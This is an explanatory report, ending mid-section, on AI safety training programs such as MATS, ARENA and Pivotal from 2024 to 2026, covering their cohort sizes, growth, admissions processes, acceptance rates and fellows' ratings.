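# AI safety training programs and where their graduates went, 2024–2026

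## What are AI safety training programs, and who goes through them?

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps, fellowships and residencies that prepare people to work on making advanced AI systems safe. The work includes alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), testing for dangerous abilities, computer security, and governance (the laws, policies and institutions around AI). Independent organisations run most of the programs, mainly in Berkeley, London and online. Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), now also runs its own.

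### Why the programs exist

The programs grew up outside universities because few universities taught the subject. Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs the research fellowship MATS, became interested in AI safety during a physics PhD in Australia. Afterwards "there wasn't much of a pipeline into the field", Kidd recalled in the 2024 talk *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*. Harvard offered its first AI safety course only in autumn 2025. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that 274 people filled in the interest form for a class of about 70.

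Some universities moved earlier, though not by much. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, reviewed courses at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon and a student-led one at Berkeley, and the syllabuses they cite for these date from 2024 and 2025. They picked examples and made no census, so older courses may exist. Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants* offered academics money to design new courses, with technical work on alignment among the topics. (Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

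Many people already working in AI had not learned the subject either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, found that 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most did not know the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The safety researchers in the sample, only about ten people, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning. Training programs try to fill both gaps in knowledge.

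MATS began as a small pilot. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that a student group in Cambridge, England, had started, to suggest promising participants. SERI interviewed them and selected some, whom it paid to study ten hours a week for six weeks. They worked through a reading list and wrote a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of alignment research. The researcher Evan Hubinger picked the readings, mentored everyone and decided who would go on to two months of original research. Kidd, who took part, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that the pilot ended up with five people.

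MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the organisers wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. For the second round, in summer 2022, SERI opened applications to anyone and listed six mentors, but still expected applicants to know as much as a graduate of the Cambridge course. Kidd and Christian Smith took over from the founders. MATS is now an independent charity whose fellows do experimental machine learning, policy analysis and biosecurity as well as theory.

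### Kinds of program

Introductory courses are the least demanding programs. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge reading course, teaches groups online in courses that take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most participants start with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialise, for example in technical safety or governance.

A bootcamp is a short full-time course in technical skills. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA, 2025) teaches machine-learning engineering in London for four or five weeks, starting with an optional week reviewing neural networks. The rest covers interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and language model testing, according to *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to the field. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and publishes its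 whole curriculum so that anyone can study it alone. Participants do exercises and do not have to produce new research, so *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) treats ARENA as preparation for the research programs.

Part-time mentored research suits people who cannot leave a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches participants with mentors who supervise them remotely. AI Safety Camp forms project teams that people apply to join.

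Fellows in a full-time research fellowship spend about two to six months on a project under a mentor and receive a living stipend. MATS is the largest of these programs. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 and puts fellows in small teams for 13 weeks to take a project from first idea to publication. Pivotal, also in London, lasts about three months. ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge, accepts people at any career stage and covers governance as well as technical work.

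Policy fellowships prepare people for government, think tanks and similar organisations. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs summer fellowships in London and Washington, and its 2027 round includes a track for people in communications, operations and program management. The Horizon fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks, and Talos trains people for AI policy work in Europe.

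When a frontier lab runs a fellowship, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, the lab chooses, pays and supervises the fellows. Lab researchers also mentor fellows at MATS and elsewhere, but an independent organisation hosts those fellows.

A residency is longer and closer to a job. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 researchers a year and pays them a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own research agendas. Usage varies, though. Anthropic's Residency is a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, Larkin notes.

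Many people pass through more than one kind of program. ARENA lists places at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its alumni's next steps, and Kidd advises prospective MATS applicants to take a BlueDot course and try other programs. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, did research on AI hardware under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Adding up the programs' alumni totals therefore overstates how many people they have trained, and two programs can each report the same job as a success.

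### A fellowship from application to extension

The summer 2026 MATS fellowship is a typical program, though more generous than most. Applications closed on 18 January for a June start. Applicants first chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who passed this stage then applied to streams within a track. A stream is the project area of one mentor or a team of mentors, who may ask for an interview, a coding test or a writing sample. MATS compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants had to be at least 18 by the start date and did not need experience in AI safety.

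For the 12 weeks, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 budget for compute (rented processors and paid access to AI models). MATS covered housing, meals and travel. Most fellows work from the Berkeley office, some from London, and a few remotely if the mentor agrees. The fellowship normally takes 40 hours a week, but fellows are not employees. Kidd explained in a January 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that a third party pays them grants while MATS provides the housing, the office and the mentors.

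Mentors usually work full-time at a frontier lab, a nonprofit or a government institute, and give each fellow at least an hour a week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours is not unusual. Streams also differ in how much choice they give fellows. In one stream, shared by mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, dozens of researchers pitch projects in the first week. Fellows try some out for about a week, then rank them. From the second week, each fellow works under the researcher who pitched their project. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and the fellows decide how to pursue it.

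An hour a week is little supervision for someone new to research, and MATS adds a research manager from its staff. The manager meets most fellows weekly and helps with stuck projects and grant applications. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

The extension begins about two weeks later and funds another 6 to 12 months of research, which fellows can do in Berkeley, in London or remotely. About 75% of fellows go on to it, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of applicants, which implies that nearly all fellows apply. Most fellows therefore spend nine months or more in the program, including the initial 12 weeks. Many are still on MATS funding six months after the symposium, which complicates any count of what alumni do afterwards.

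MATS's terms for fellows improved quickly during 2026. For the autumn cohort, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, about the same as in summer, and a compute budget of $8,000 a month, twice the summer rate. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute budget for technical tracks to as much as $16,000 a month, which is more than a summer 2026 fellow could spend on compute in the whole program.

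### Who takes part

The median MATS fellow is 27, Kidd told the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The youngest are 18, because MATS cannot take minors, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% have no bachelor's degree; most of these are undergraduates, but some may never have applied to a university. About 15% already have a PhD. The remaining two-thirds or so have a bachelor's or master's degree but no doctorate, although a doctorate has been the standard way into research in the field.

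These are rounded figures that a director gave in an interview on a podcast MATS sponsors. They fit what Kidd reported earlier. In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd described the median fellow in a 2024 cohort as a 26-year-old man studying for a master's degree. Most fellows at that time were men. About half of all fellows come from outside the United States.

MATS has no formal entry requirements, but Kidd says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that in practice applicants need a finished piece of work to show. The alumni whose testimonials MATS publishes include an undergraduate at the University of Texas, a founder with no academic background, and a researcher who already had a PhD in machine learning. So for many fellows, MATS is a change of direction after earlier training. The MATS figures do not describe other programs. Someone who reads for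 a few hours a week on a BlueDot course makes a much smaller commitment than someone who moves to Berkeley for the summer, and BlueDot participants probably come from a wider range of jobs and ages.

### How large the field is

By one count, the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the total had reached about 1,100, with 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. For the 2025 figure, the compiler found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations using Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and added up estimates of how many staff at each worked on AI safety.

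The method misses people who do safety research outside self-described AI safety organisations, including many academics. The compiler accepted this criticism. Chinese research institutes hardly appear. The figures for frontier labs are round guesses: 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

The list also overcounts in places. It includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. One critic pointed out that not every employee of a safety organisation works on safety, but still expected the omissions to outweigh that overcount, which would make 1,100 too low.

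The growth rate is less certain than the total. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 489 non-technical workers on the 2025 list, but the estimate for 2022 was 100. Either those organisations roughly tripled their staff in three years or the earlier count missed many people. Another analyst reworked the compiler's earlier figures, with minor changes to how organisations were sorted, and estimated 267 technical staff, with a 90% confidence interval from 110 to 552. The growth estimate for technical staff is more reliable because the 2025 list records when each organisation began. The list implies growth of about 21% a year, although the compiler applied present-day staff numbers to organisations that had started much smaller.

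BlueDot estimates that a few thousand people are "working to make AI go well", which is a looser category, but it doesn't explain how it reached that number. On either figure, the field is small enough for a single program to matter. By January 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, equal to two-fifths of the 1,100, though not all of the fellows stayed in AI safety.

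## How much did the programs grow from 2024 to 2026?

MATS probably took in about 300 fellows in 2026, twice as many as in 2024. Most of the increase came from a third yearly cohort, which it added in autumn 2026. Its individual cohorts grew more slowly, from about 90 fellows in summer 2024 to about 120 in summer 2026. ARENA's cohorts hardly changed in size.

### Cohort sizes

MATS has published a size for almost every recent cohort. The table's baseline figure, for summer 2023, comes from a review by the staff of the program, formerly called SERI MATS. The figures for winter 2024 and summer 2025 come from MATS's *Winter 2024* and *Summer 2025*, and the summer 2024 figure comes from *Guang-Yuan Hao*, MATS's profile of a fellow in that cohort. MATS gave the winter 2026 figure when it published that cohort's research posters. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows, and *How has the applicant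 pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of its admissions data, also puts the number of offers at about 120.

The winter 2025 figure is the least certain. MATS expected to accept 80 people, and in March 2025 it wrote that its last two programs had supported "~80-90 scholars", presumably in each (MATS, 2025). The summer 2024 cohort had 90, so the calculations below use 80 for winter. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the dates and research areas of the autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December, but not its size.

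| Program | Cohort | Participants | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| MATS | Winter 2024 | 63 | 20 |
| MATS | Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| MATS | Winter 2025 | about 80 | – |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| MATS | Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 |
| MATS | Autumn 2026 | not stated | not stated |
| ARENA | 7.0 | 29 | – |
| ARENA | 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 27 | – |
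| Pivotal | seven cohorts | 129 in total, about 18 each | – |

Other programs added places too. ERA ran a winter cohort in 2026, and Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, had restarted by January 2026, according to Kidd. Kidd also put annual growth in applications to BlueDot's courses at about 370%. That figure measures interest in short, mostly part-time courses and is weak evidence of how many people finish one.

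### Has MATS doubled every year?

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that MATS had been growing "two X per year over our entire history". That is about right for cohort size if measured from the pilot. Five people did the pilot's research phase in early 2022 and about 120 did the summer 2026 program, a 24-fold increase in a little over four years, which is slightly more than doubling every year would have produced.

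But most of that growth came before 2024. Summer cohorts doubled from 60 in 2023 to 120 in 2026, growing about 26% a year. Winter cohorts grew even more slowly, from 63 in 2024 to 87 in 2026.

Yearly intake followed a similar pattern until 2026. MATS took about 153 fellows in 2024 (63 plus 90) and about 178 in 2025 (80 plus 98), an increase of 16%. The winter and summer cohorts of 2026 total 207, which is 16% more than in all of 2025. If the autumn cohort was as large as the average of those two, MATS took about 310 fellows in 2026, roughly 75% more than the year before. Most of that increase would come from adding a third cohort, which raises intake by half even if cohorts stay the same size. For intake to have doubled in 2026, the autumn cohort would have needed about 150 fellows, more than MATS has ever taken at once.

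Kidd may have been talking about MATS's staff rather than its fellows. The remark came in a list of fast-growing teams, just after Anthropic's alignment science team (tripling each year) and the nonprofit FAR AI (doubling).

Headcounts also miss some of the growth, because fellows now stay longer. The summer program ran for 10 weeks in 2025 and 12 in 2026, so the total time fellows spent in it rose by 47% while their number rose by 22%. From summer 2023 to summer 2025, the main cohort grew by 63%, while the extension that followed it almost tripled. MATS reported 26 scholars in the extension after summer 2023 and 36 in the next one, and the records behind its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* show at least 75 after summer 2025. The share of fellows who continued into the extension rose from less than half in 2023 to about three-quarters in 2025.

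### Why the totals do not add up

MATS counted 213 scholars in its first five programs, up to April 2024, and a total of 446 fellows by the end of 2025. Adding the three cohorts between those dates to the 213 gives about 481, about 35 more than MATS's own total. MATS counted 631 alumni in its call for applications for the winter 2027 cohort, which closed in September 2026.

People who came back for a second cohort probably explain the gap. MATS's publication records list each fellow only under their latest cohort. They list 51 people for winter 2024, when 63 took part, and 75 for summer 2024, when about 90 did. The shortfall is about 7 for winter 2025 and 2 for summer 2025, and there is none for winter 2026. Returning fellows would produce this pattern, since people from older cohorts have had more chances to come back. Gaps in the older records could produce it too, but the shortfalls for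 the four cohorts from winter 2024 to summer 2025 total about 36, close to the 35 that need explaining. If returning fellows do explain the gap, about 7% of places went to people MATS had already counted.

In another announcement, for the summer 2026 program, MATS gave a higher total of "over 500 researchers" since late 2021. This would be consistent with the 446 if the new total also counted the 87 fellows from winter 2026. The 446 excludes another 200 to 300 people who, Kidd said, went through training programs that MATS helped run.

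### ARENA stayed small

ARENA's last three runs each had 26 to 29 participants. The program has grown by running more often and expanding its curriculum. For the summer 2026 run, it added a chapter on alignment science, new interpretability methods, and material on AI control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm).

ARENA's eighth run could have been somewhat larger. ARENA says in one place that it selected 35 people, eight of whom could not come, and in another that it made 30 offers. Of the 27 who started, one left partway through.

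ARENA wants to scale up soon. Participants estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, compared with five weeks in the program, and one wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, but they suggest that a published curriculum is not a substitute for a place in the program. A bootcamp should be easier to enlarge than a research fellowship, because one teacher can take a whole room through the same exercises. ARENA had a head teaching assistant and three others who took turns. A fellowship that adds 27 fellows needs 27 more places on research projects, and mentors to supervise them.

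### New kinds of places

MATS added two tracks in autumn 2026, bringing its total to seven. In the Founding and Field-Building track, fellows spend 12 weeks setting up a new organisation or program, with weekly guidance from people who have run one. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says the track is needed because AI safety has more promising ideas than managers to carry them out, and more funding than it can put to use. If the track works, it should create jobs for graduates of the other tracks, whereas adding research fellows would increase competition for existing jobs.

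The Biosecurity track covers research on how advanced AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe and how to defend against one. MATS wants projects with a realistic chance of making a difference within 6 to 12 months, and it expects fellows to handle information that could help an attacker carefully. One group of mentors studies stockpiles of protective equipment and improvised shelters. Another group models which measures against pandemics give the best value, and how that changes if AI helps people design pathogens.

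Some of this biosecurity work needs no machine learning, and much of it would be useful against a natural pandemic, so it counts as AI safety only under a broad definition. MATS's statistics may or may not include a biosecurity fellow who joins a public health agency as working in the field, depending on how MATS defines the field.

The MATS Residency is for more experienced people. In January 2026, Kidd said only that MATS was considering a one- to two-year program for senior researchers. If all 30 places were filled for a full year, salaries alone would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million. The lowest salary is about 1.7 times what a fellow would receive for a year in the extension at MATS's announced 2027 rate. The residency adds at most a tenth to MATS's yearly intake, and its residents could already lead research, so MATS is paying for research as much as for training.

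### What limits growth

More researchers apply to mentor at MATS than it accepts. For winter 2025, 87 applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, almost three times the number of scholars MATS planned to take. For summer 2025, 115 applied and MATS used 57. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts MATS's acceptance rate for mentors at 100% in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

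The number of mentors has also grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 and 1.2 in summer 2026. The drop partly reflects how mentors are counted, because in some streams a large group of researchers shares the same fellows, and several may supervise one project. Even so, people who applied to mentor in winter 2025 asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each. At that rate, the 100 mentors of summer 2026 could have supervised about 260 fellows.

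Popular mentors are harder to replace. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS scholars, roughly a tenth of everyone who has been through the program. Evan Hubinger mentored the pilot, and Kidd calls him probably its most important source of new research directions, but he had no time to mentor in summer 2026. MATS can find another mentor, but fellows may learn less from the replacement, and employers may give the replacement's recommendations less weight.

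A second limit is the program's capacity to support its fellows. They need desks, housing and research managers, and the extension increases the number who need support at once. If three-quarters of the winter and summer 2026 fellows continued, up to 155 could have been in the extension when the autumn cohort arrived, although some would have been working remotely. MATS also outgrew the organisation that handled its legal and financial affairs, so it became an independent charity in 2024. Running three cohorts a year is one way around a shortage of space, because the same offices and housing serve new fellows for at least 32 weeks a year instead of 20.

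Space is already tight in London. ARENA works from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where most of MATS's extension fellows from winter 2024 also worked. Four of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 said the office had become so crowded that they found it hard to concentrate. Others liked the bustle, and participants rated the value of being there at 9.4 out of 10 on average. They complained more about housing. Group accommodation in London is expensive and scarce in summer, and ARENA's participants slept in rooms without air conditioning, 40 minutes from the office, during a series of heatwaves. A larger cohort would make both problems worse unless ARENA moved or ran at another time of year.

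Visas are another, smaller constraint on MATS. It can sponsor visas for the United States but not for Britain, so its London office cannot take everyone who has trouble getting into the United States.

Money seems to be less of a constraint, at least for MATS. In September 2024 MATS wrote that it was "not funding constrained" for its winter cohort, though it was still seeking donations for the following summer. Since then it has enlarged its cohorts, added a third one and raised stipends, a combination that would be unlikely if it were short of money. Kidd also said that most fellows spend far less than their computing budget, so computing power is not limiting the program either.

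The MATS extension costs more in stipends than the 12-week main program. At the rates for winter 2027, a fellow receives about $17,000 for the main program, then $7,680 a month in the extension. For every 100 fellows, MATS would pay about $1.7 million in stipends during the main program. If 75 of them continued, it would pay another $3.5 million for 6-month extensions or $6.9 million for 12-month ones. If funding became tight, MATS could therefore save more by shortening extensions than by admitting fewer people. Smaller programs may be in a different position, since MATS is the best known in the field and has had several years to win over funders.

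### How many people finish each year

No one publishes a total for the whole field, but we can roughly estimate one for 2026 from the three programs with usable figures. The estimate assumes that MATS's autumn cohort had 80 to 120 fellows and that ARENA and Pivotal each ran twice.

| Program | Calculation | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 87 + 120 + (80 to 120) | 287 to 327 |
| ARENA | 29 + 26 | 55 |
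| Pivotal | 2 × 18 | about 36 |
| Total | | about 380 to 420 |

The total counts some people more than once. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 were already working in AI safety or had come from another fellowship. If between 10% and 30% of the total is double counting, the three programs trained about 270 to 380 different people. That is a quarter to a third of the roughly 1,100 people who worked in AI safety in September 2025. Including LASR Labs, ERA, Astra, the policy fellowships and the frontier labs' own programs would raise the figure, but it would also add more double counting.

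By comparison, the field was growing by 21% to 25% a year, or about 230 to 275 people. Three programs alone are therefore training about as many people as the field adds, or more. There may still be enough jobs for them, because some graduates replace people who leave, some already had jobs in the field, and others go back to a degree or work in academic groups that the count of 1,100 mostly missed. But intake at MATS rose by perhaps 75% in 2026, and most of that increase has not yet reached employers. Most fellows go on to the extension, so many who started in 2026 will not look for a permanent job until 2027.

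## How hard is it to get in, and how are applicants chosen?

Even after this growth, the programs reject most applicants. MATS and ARENA each accepted about 5% to 6% of applicants for summer 2026, and Pivotal usually accepts about 3%. But many people apply to several programs, or to the same one more than once, so their chance of getting in somewhere is higher than these rates.

### Acceptance rates

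ARENA received about 370 applications for its seventh run and 571 for its eighth. It reports two different counts of offers for the eighth run, 30 and 35, which imply acceptance rates of 5.3% and 6.1%. The higher count is more likely correct because it equals the number who started plus the number who could not come. The share of applicants who took up a place fell from 7.8% in the seventh run to 4.7% in the eighth.

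Pivotal Research says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programs accept 1% to 5%. Part-time remote programs are easier to get into. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to one applicant.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round. Kidd later gave a rate of about 15% in a comment written before MATS published its first alumni analysis, so in 2024 at the latest. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of those who submitted the first form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The table uses MATS's counts of completed applications and the cohort sizes given earlier.

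| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 7.6% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | about 80 | 9.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | 5.4% |

Applications probably jumped in summer 2026 because MATS changed how it counted them. Under the earlier process, MATS considered only people who had submitted the general form and applied to at least one stream. In summer 2026, the general form alone seems to have counted as a completed application. The 4.3% acceptance rate for summer 2025 implies that about 2,280 people submitted the general form that year, slightly more than in 2026. If so, demand for the summer program hardly changed, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.4% because MATS added places.

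### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of admissions at any of these programs is a website of 31 analyses, MATS (2026), dated 10 May. The site names no publisher, but it is almost certainly MATS's own work. It draws on application records and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would hold, and recommends changes to MATS's next admissions round. One analysis, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits someone called Sanyu with rescoring old applications, and MATS lists a Sanyu on its staff who runs the application process. (MATS numbers its cohorts, and 10.0 is summer 2026.)

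The site's tables are a safer guide than its commentary. An AI model seems to have written much of the commentary, and some of it contradicts the tables. For example, the commentary describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

Applicants began with a general form, which MATS expected to take one to two hours. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell short. It also compared applicants with individual streams and recommended whether each stream should consider them. Mentors could see these recommendations but did not have to follow them.

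MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* found that the model had recommended the applicant in 251 of the 257 cases (97.7%) where a stream went on to rank someone. But the model recommended the applicant in 91% of all cases, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the 257. The figure also covers only applicants who reached the last stage, so it cannot show how many good applicants the first screen rejected.

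In the second stage, a language model scored applicants against written criteria. About three-quarters of applicants had chosen the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models. For that track, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

- Composite score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

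Before applying the formula, MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant.

An imaginary applicant with research experience in an adjacent area scores 3 out of 4 for research, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills.

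- Research skills: 3 × 0.85 = 2.55
- Technical execution: 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.9
- Composite score: (0.50 × 2.55) + (0.35 × 2.9) + (0.15 × 2) = 2.59

This is slightly above 2.46, the average for empirical applicants who reached the last stage. The same person would have scored 2.82 with directly relevant research and 2.22 with distant research. That 0.60 gap is twice what the applicant would gain by raising soft skills from 2 to a perfect 4. The formula therefore puts strong researchers from other fields at a disadvantage to people who have already done research close to what the mentors do.

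In the third stage, each stream's mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS planned to send about 600 applicants from the empirical track to this stage, but 791 people who had chosen that track reached it. Some may have reached it through a second track, and MATS made exceptions for others, including 118 people with lower scores.

| Summer 2026 | People | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
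| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Applied to streams | 1,059 | 48% |
| Interested at least one stream | 519 | 49% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | about 120 | 63% |

MATS's central review removed about half of the applicants, and the streams then chose about one in nine of the rest. Another 63 people went on a waiting list. So mentors made most of the decisions, although a language model did the early sorting.

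For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS gave all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test and some empirical applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and a matching process gives each applicant at most one offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says applicants may be disqualified for using a language model to write their answers, unless the test allows it.

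### Do the scores identify good researchers?

The composite score predicted mentors' choices fairly well. When MATS divided empirical applicants into five equal groups by score, streams ranked 28.7% of the top group, 8.4% of the second and 3% or less of the others. Part of that difference arose because applicants with low scores rarely reached the streams at all. Among those who did, a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

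MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* looked at CodeSignal, an online coding test, in the three cohorts from winter 2025 to winter 2026. Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of them. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks because only people who got in have performance ratings. Those admitted despite poor coding scores must usually have impressed mentors in another way, which can hide a real link between coding ability and performance. The test could still help rule people out even if it can't separate good fellows from very good ones.

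All the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. Each estimate comes from only 37 to 58 fellows, and the ratings are crude, since mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to do so on all of them. Still, if applications leave two-thirds or more of the variation unexplained, MATS must be rejecting many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

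### How ARENA and Pivotal choose

ARENA's selection is simpler because it has no mentors to match applicants with. Applications for the summer 2026 run were open for two weeks, until 8 March. The coding test ran from 19 March to 5 April, and the interviews took five days. ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April, about six weeks before the course began.

ARENA looks for technical ability, especially in the programming language Python, and for people who are likely to work on AI safety rather than general AI development. A coding test can measure technical ability, but applicants' career plans are harder to judge because they know which answer ARENA wants to hear. ARENA deals with this partly by advertising in places that people interested in AI safety already follow, such as the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Its 571 applicants were therefore partly self-selected, so a program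 that advertised more widely could report a lower acceptance rate without being harder to get into.

Pivotal asks shortlisted applicants to complete a short video interview, a task set by the mentor and a personal interview. It also offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it accepts. Pivotal turns down 97% of applicants, so it probably offers this reward because it thinks very strong candidates are scarce.

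### A program's rate is not a person's chance

Suppose the same 2,000 people apply to five programs with 100 places each. Each program reports an acceptance rate of 5%, but if 500 different people fill the places, 25% of the applicants get in somewhere. The share would be lower if some people did several programs, or if the programs made offers to the same people and left places empty when those people declined.

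The programs sometimes accept the same people. One student applied to seven programs for 2025 and 2026 and got offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. By the student's account, SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants and ERA about 1%. If every applicant had those chances and the decisions were independent, fewer than one in 500 people who applied to both would get offers from both. MATS rejected the same student, although its acceptance rate is higher than ERA's.

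Chances also vary widely within a program. At MATS in summer 2026, an empirical applicant in the top fifth by score was about 30 times as likely to be on a stream's list as one in the bottom fifth. The choice of stream mattered too. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, ranked five of his 396 applicants, while Abram Demski, who works on theory, ranked 13 of 60. Applicants who reached this stage applied to between eight and nine streams on average, so the 1.3% in Sharkey's stream was not their overall chance.

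People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants. About 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The relative gap was smaller among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, at 25.9% against 14.6%. Some returning applicants had probably gained experience since their first attempt, while weaker candidates may have given up. MATS did not record how far people had got the first time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

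### What applying costs

The student with three offers spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to streams, two on the coding test and three on a mentor's work test. The student's seven applications took about 60 hours in total. The ERA application took three and a half hours and led to an offer, so a competitive program doesn't necessarily require a long application.

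Those are one person's figures. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent an hour and a half on the general form, and the 1,059 who went on to apply to streams spent another ten hours each, applicants together spent more than 100 hours for every offer MATS made.

MATS's central review should have reduced wasted effort, because about half of the applicants stopped before writing anything for individual streams. Pivotal worked out how much time applying took, then shortened its main form to under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Astra lets applicants reuse their MATS coding score and references.

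### What happens to people who are turned down

Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who cannot find a better option. Kidd thought the best alternative for many of them is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job, which can be frustrating for someone who expects very advanced AI soon. Kidd liked the idea of publishing application statistics or giving rejected applicants tailored advice, but called the advice "really expensive".

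In September 2026 a rejected applicant published an updated review of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all encouraged people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which applicants to advanced fellowships have probably already heard of. Some organisations sent only a few generic sentences. MATS gave one person who reached the third stage long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, had seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. Horizon invited its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

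The review's main proposal was to stop treating all rejected applicants alike. Someone who narrowly missed a place needs encouragement or an introduction to another program, while someone who applied to a technical program but would suit policy work needs redirecting. Other proposals were a standard letter that any program could use, a shared database of applicants and an event where people who narrowly missed out could meet other organisations.

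A standard letter would take little work. Sharing applicants is harder, because programs may not trust each other's judgement and data protection law may limit what they can pass on. Sharing could save strong applicants from starting again with each program, and programs from assessing the same person several times, but it would not create more places.

### Are the people who get in better than before?

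A program's acceptance rate can fall without its entrants getting better. If a program receives 500 more applications from people it would never accept, its rate falls but the same people get in. The same thing happens when people reapply or apply to more programs at once.

The most direct evidence is mentors' ratings of MATS fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages four scores: skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission.

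| MATS cohort | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2025 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

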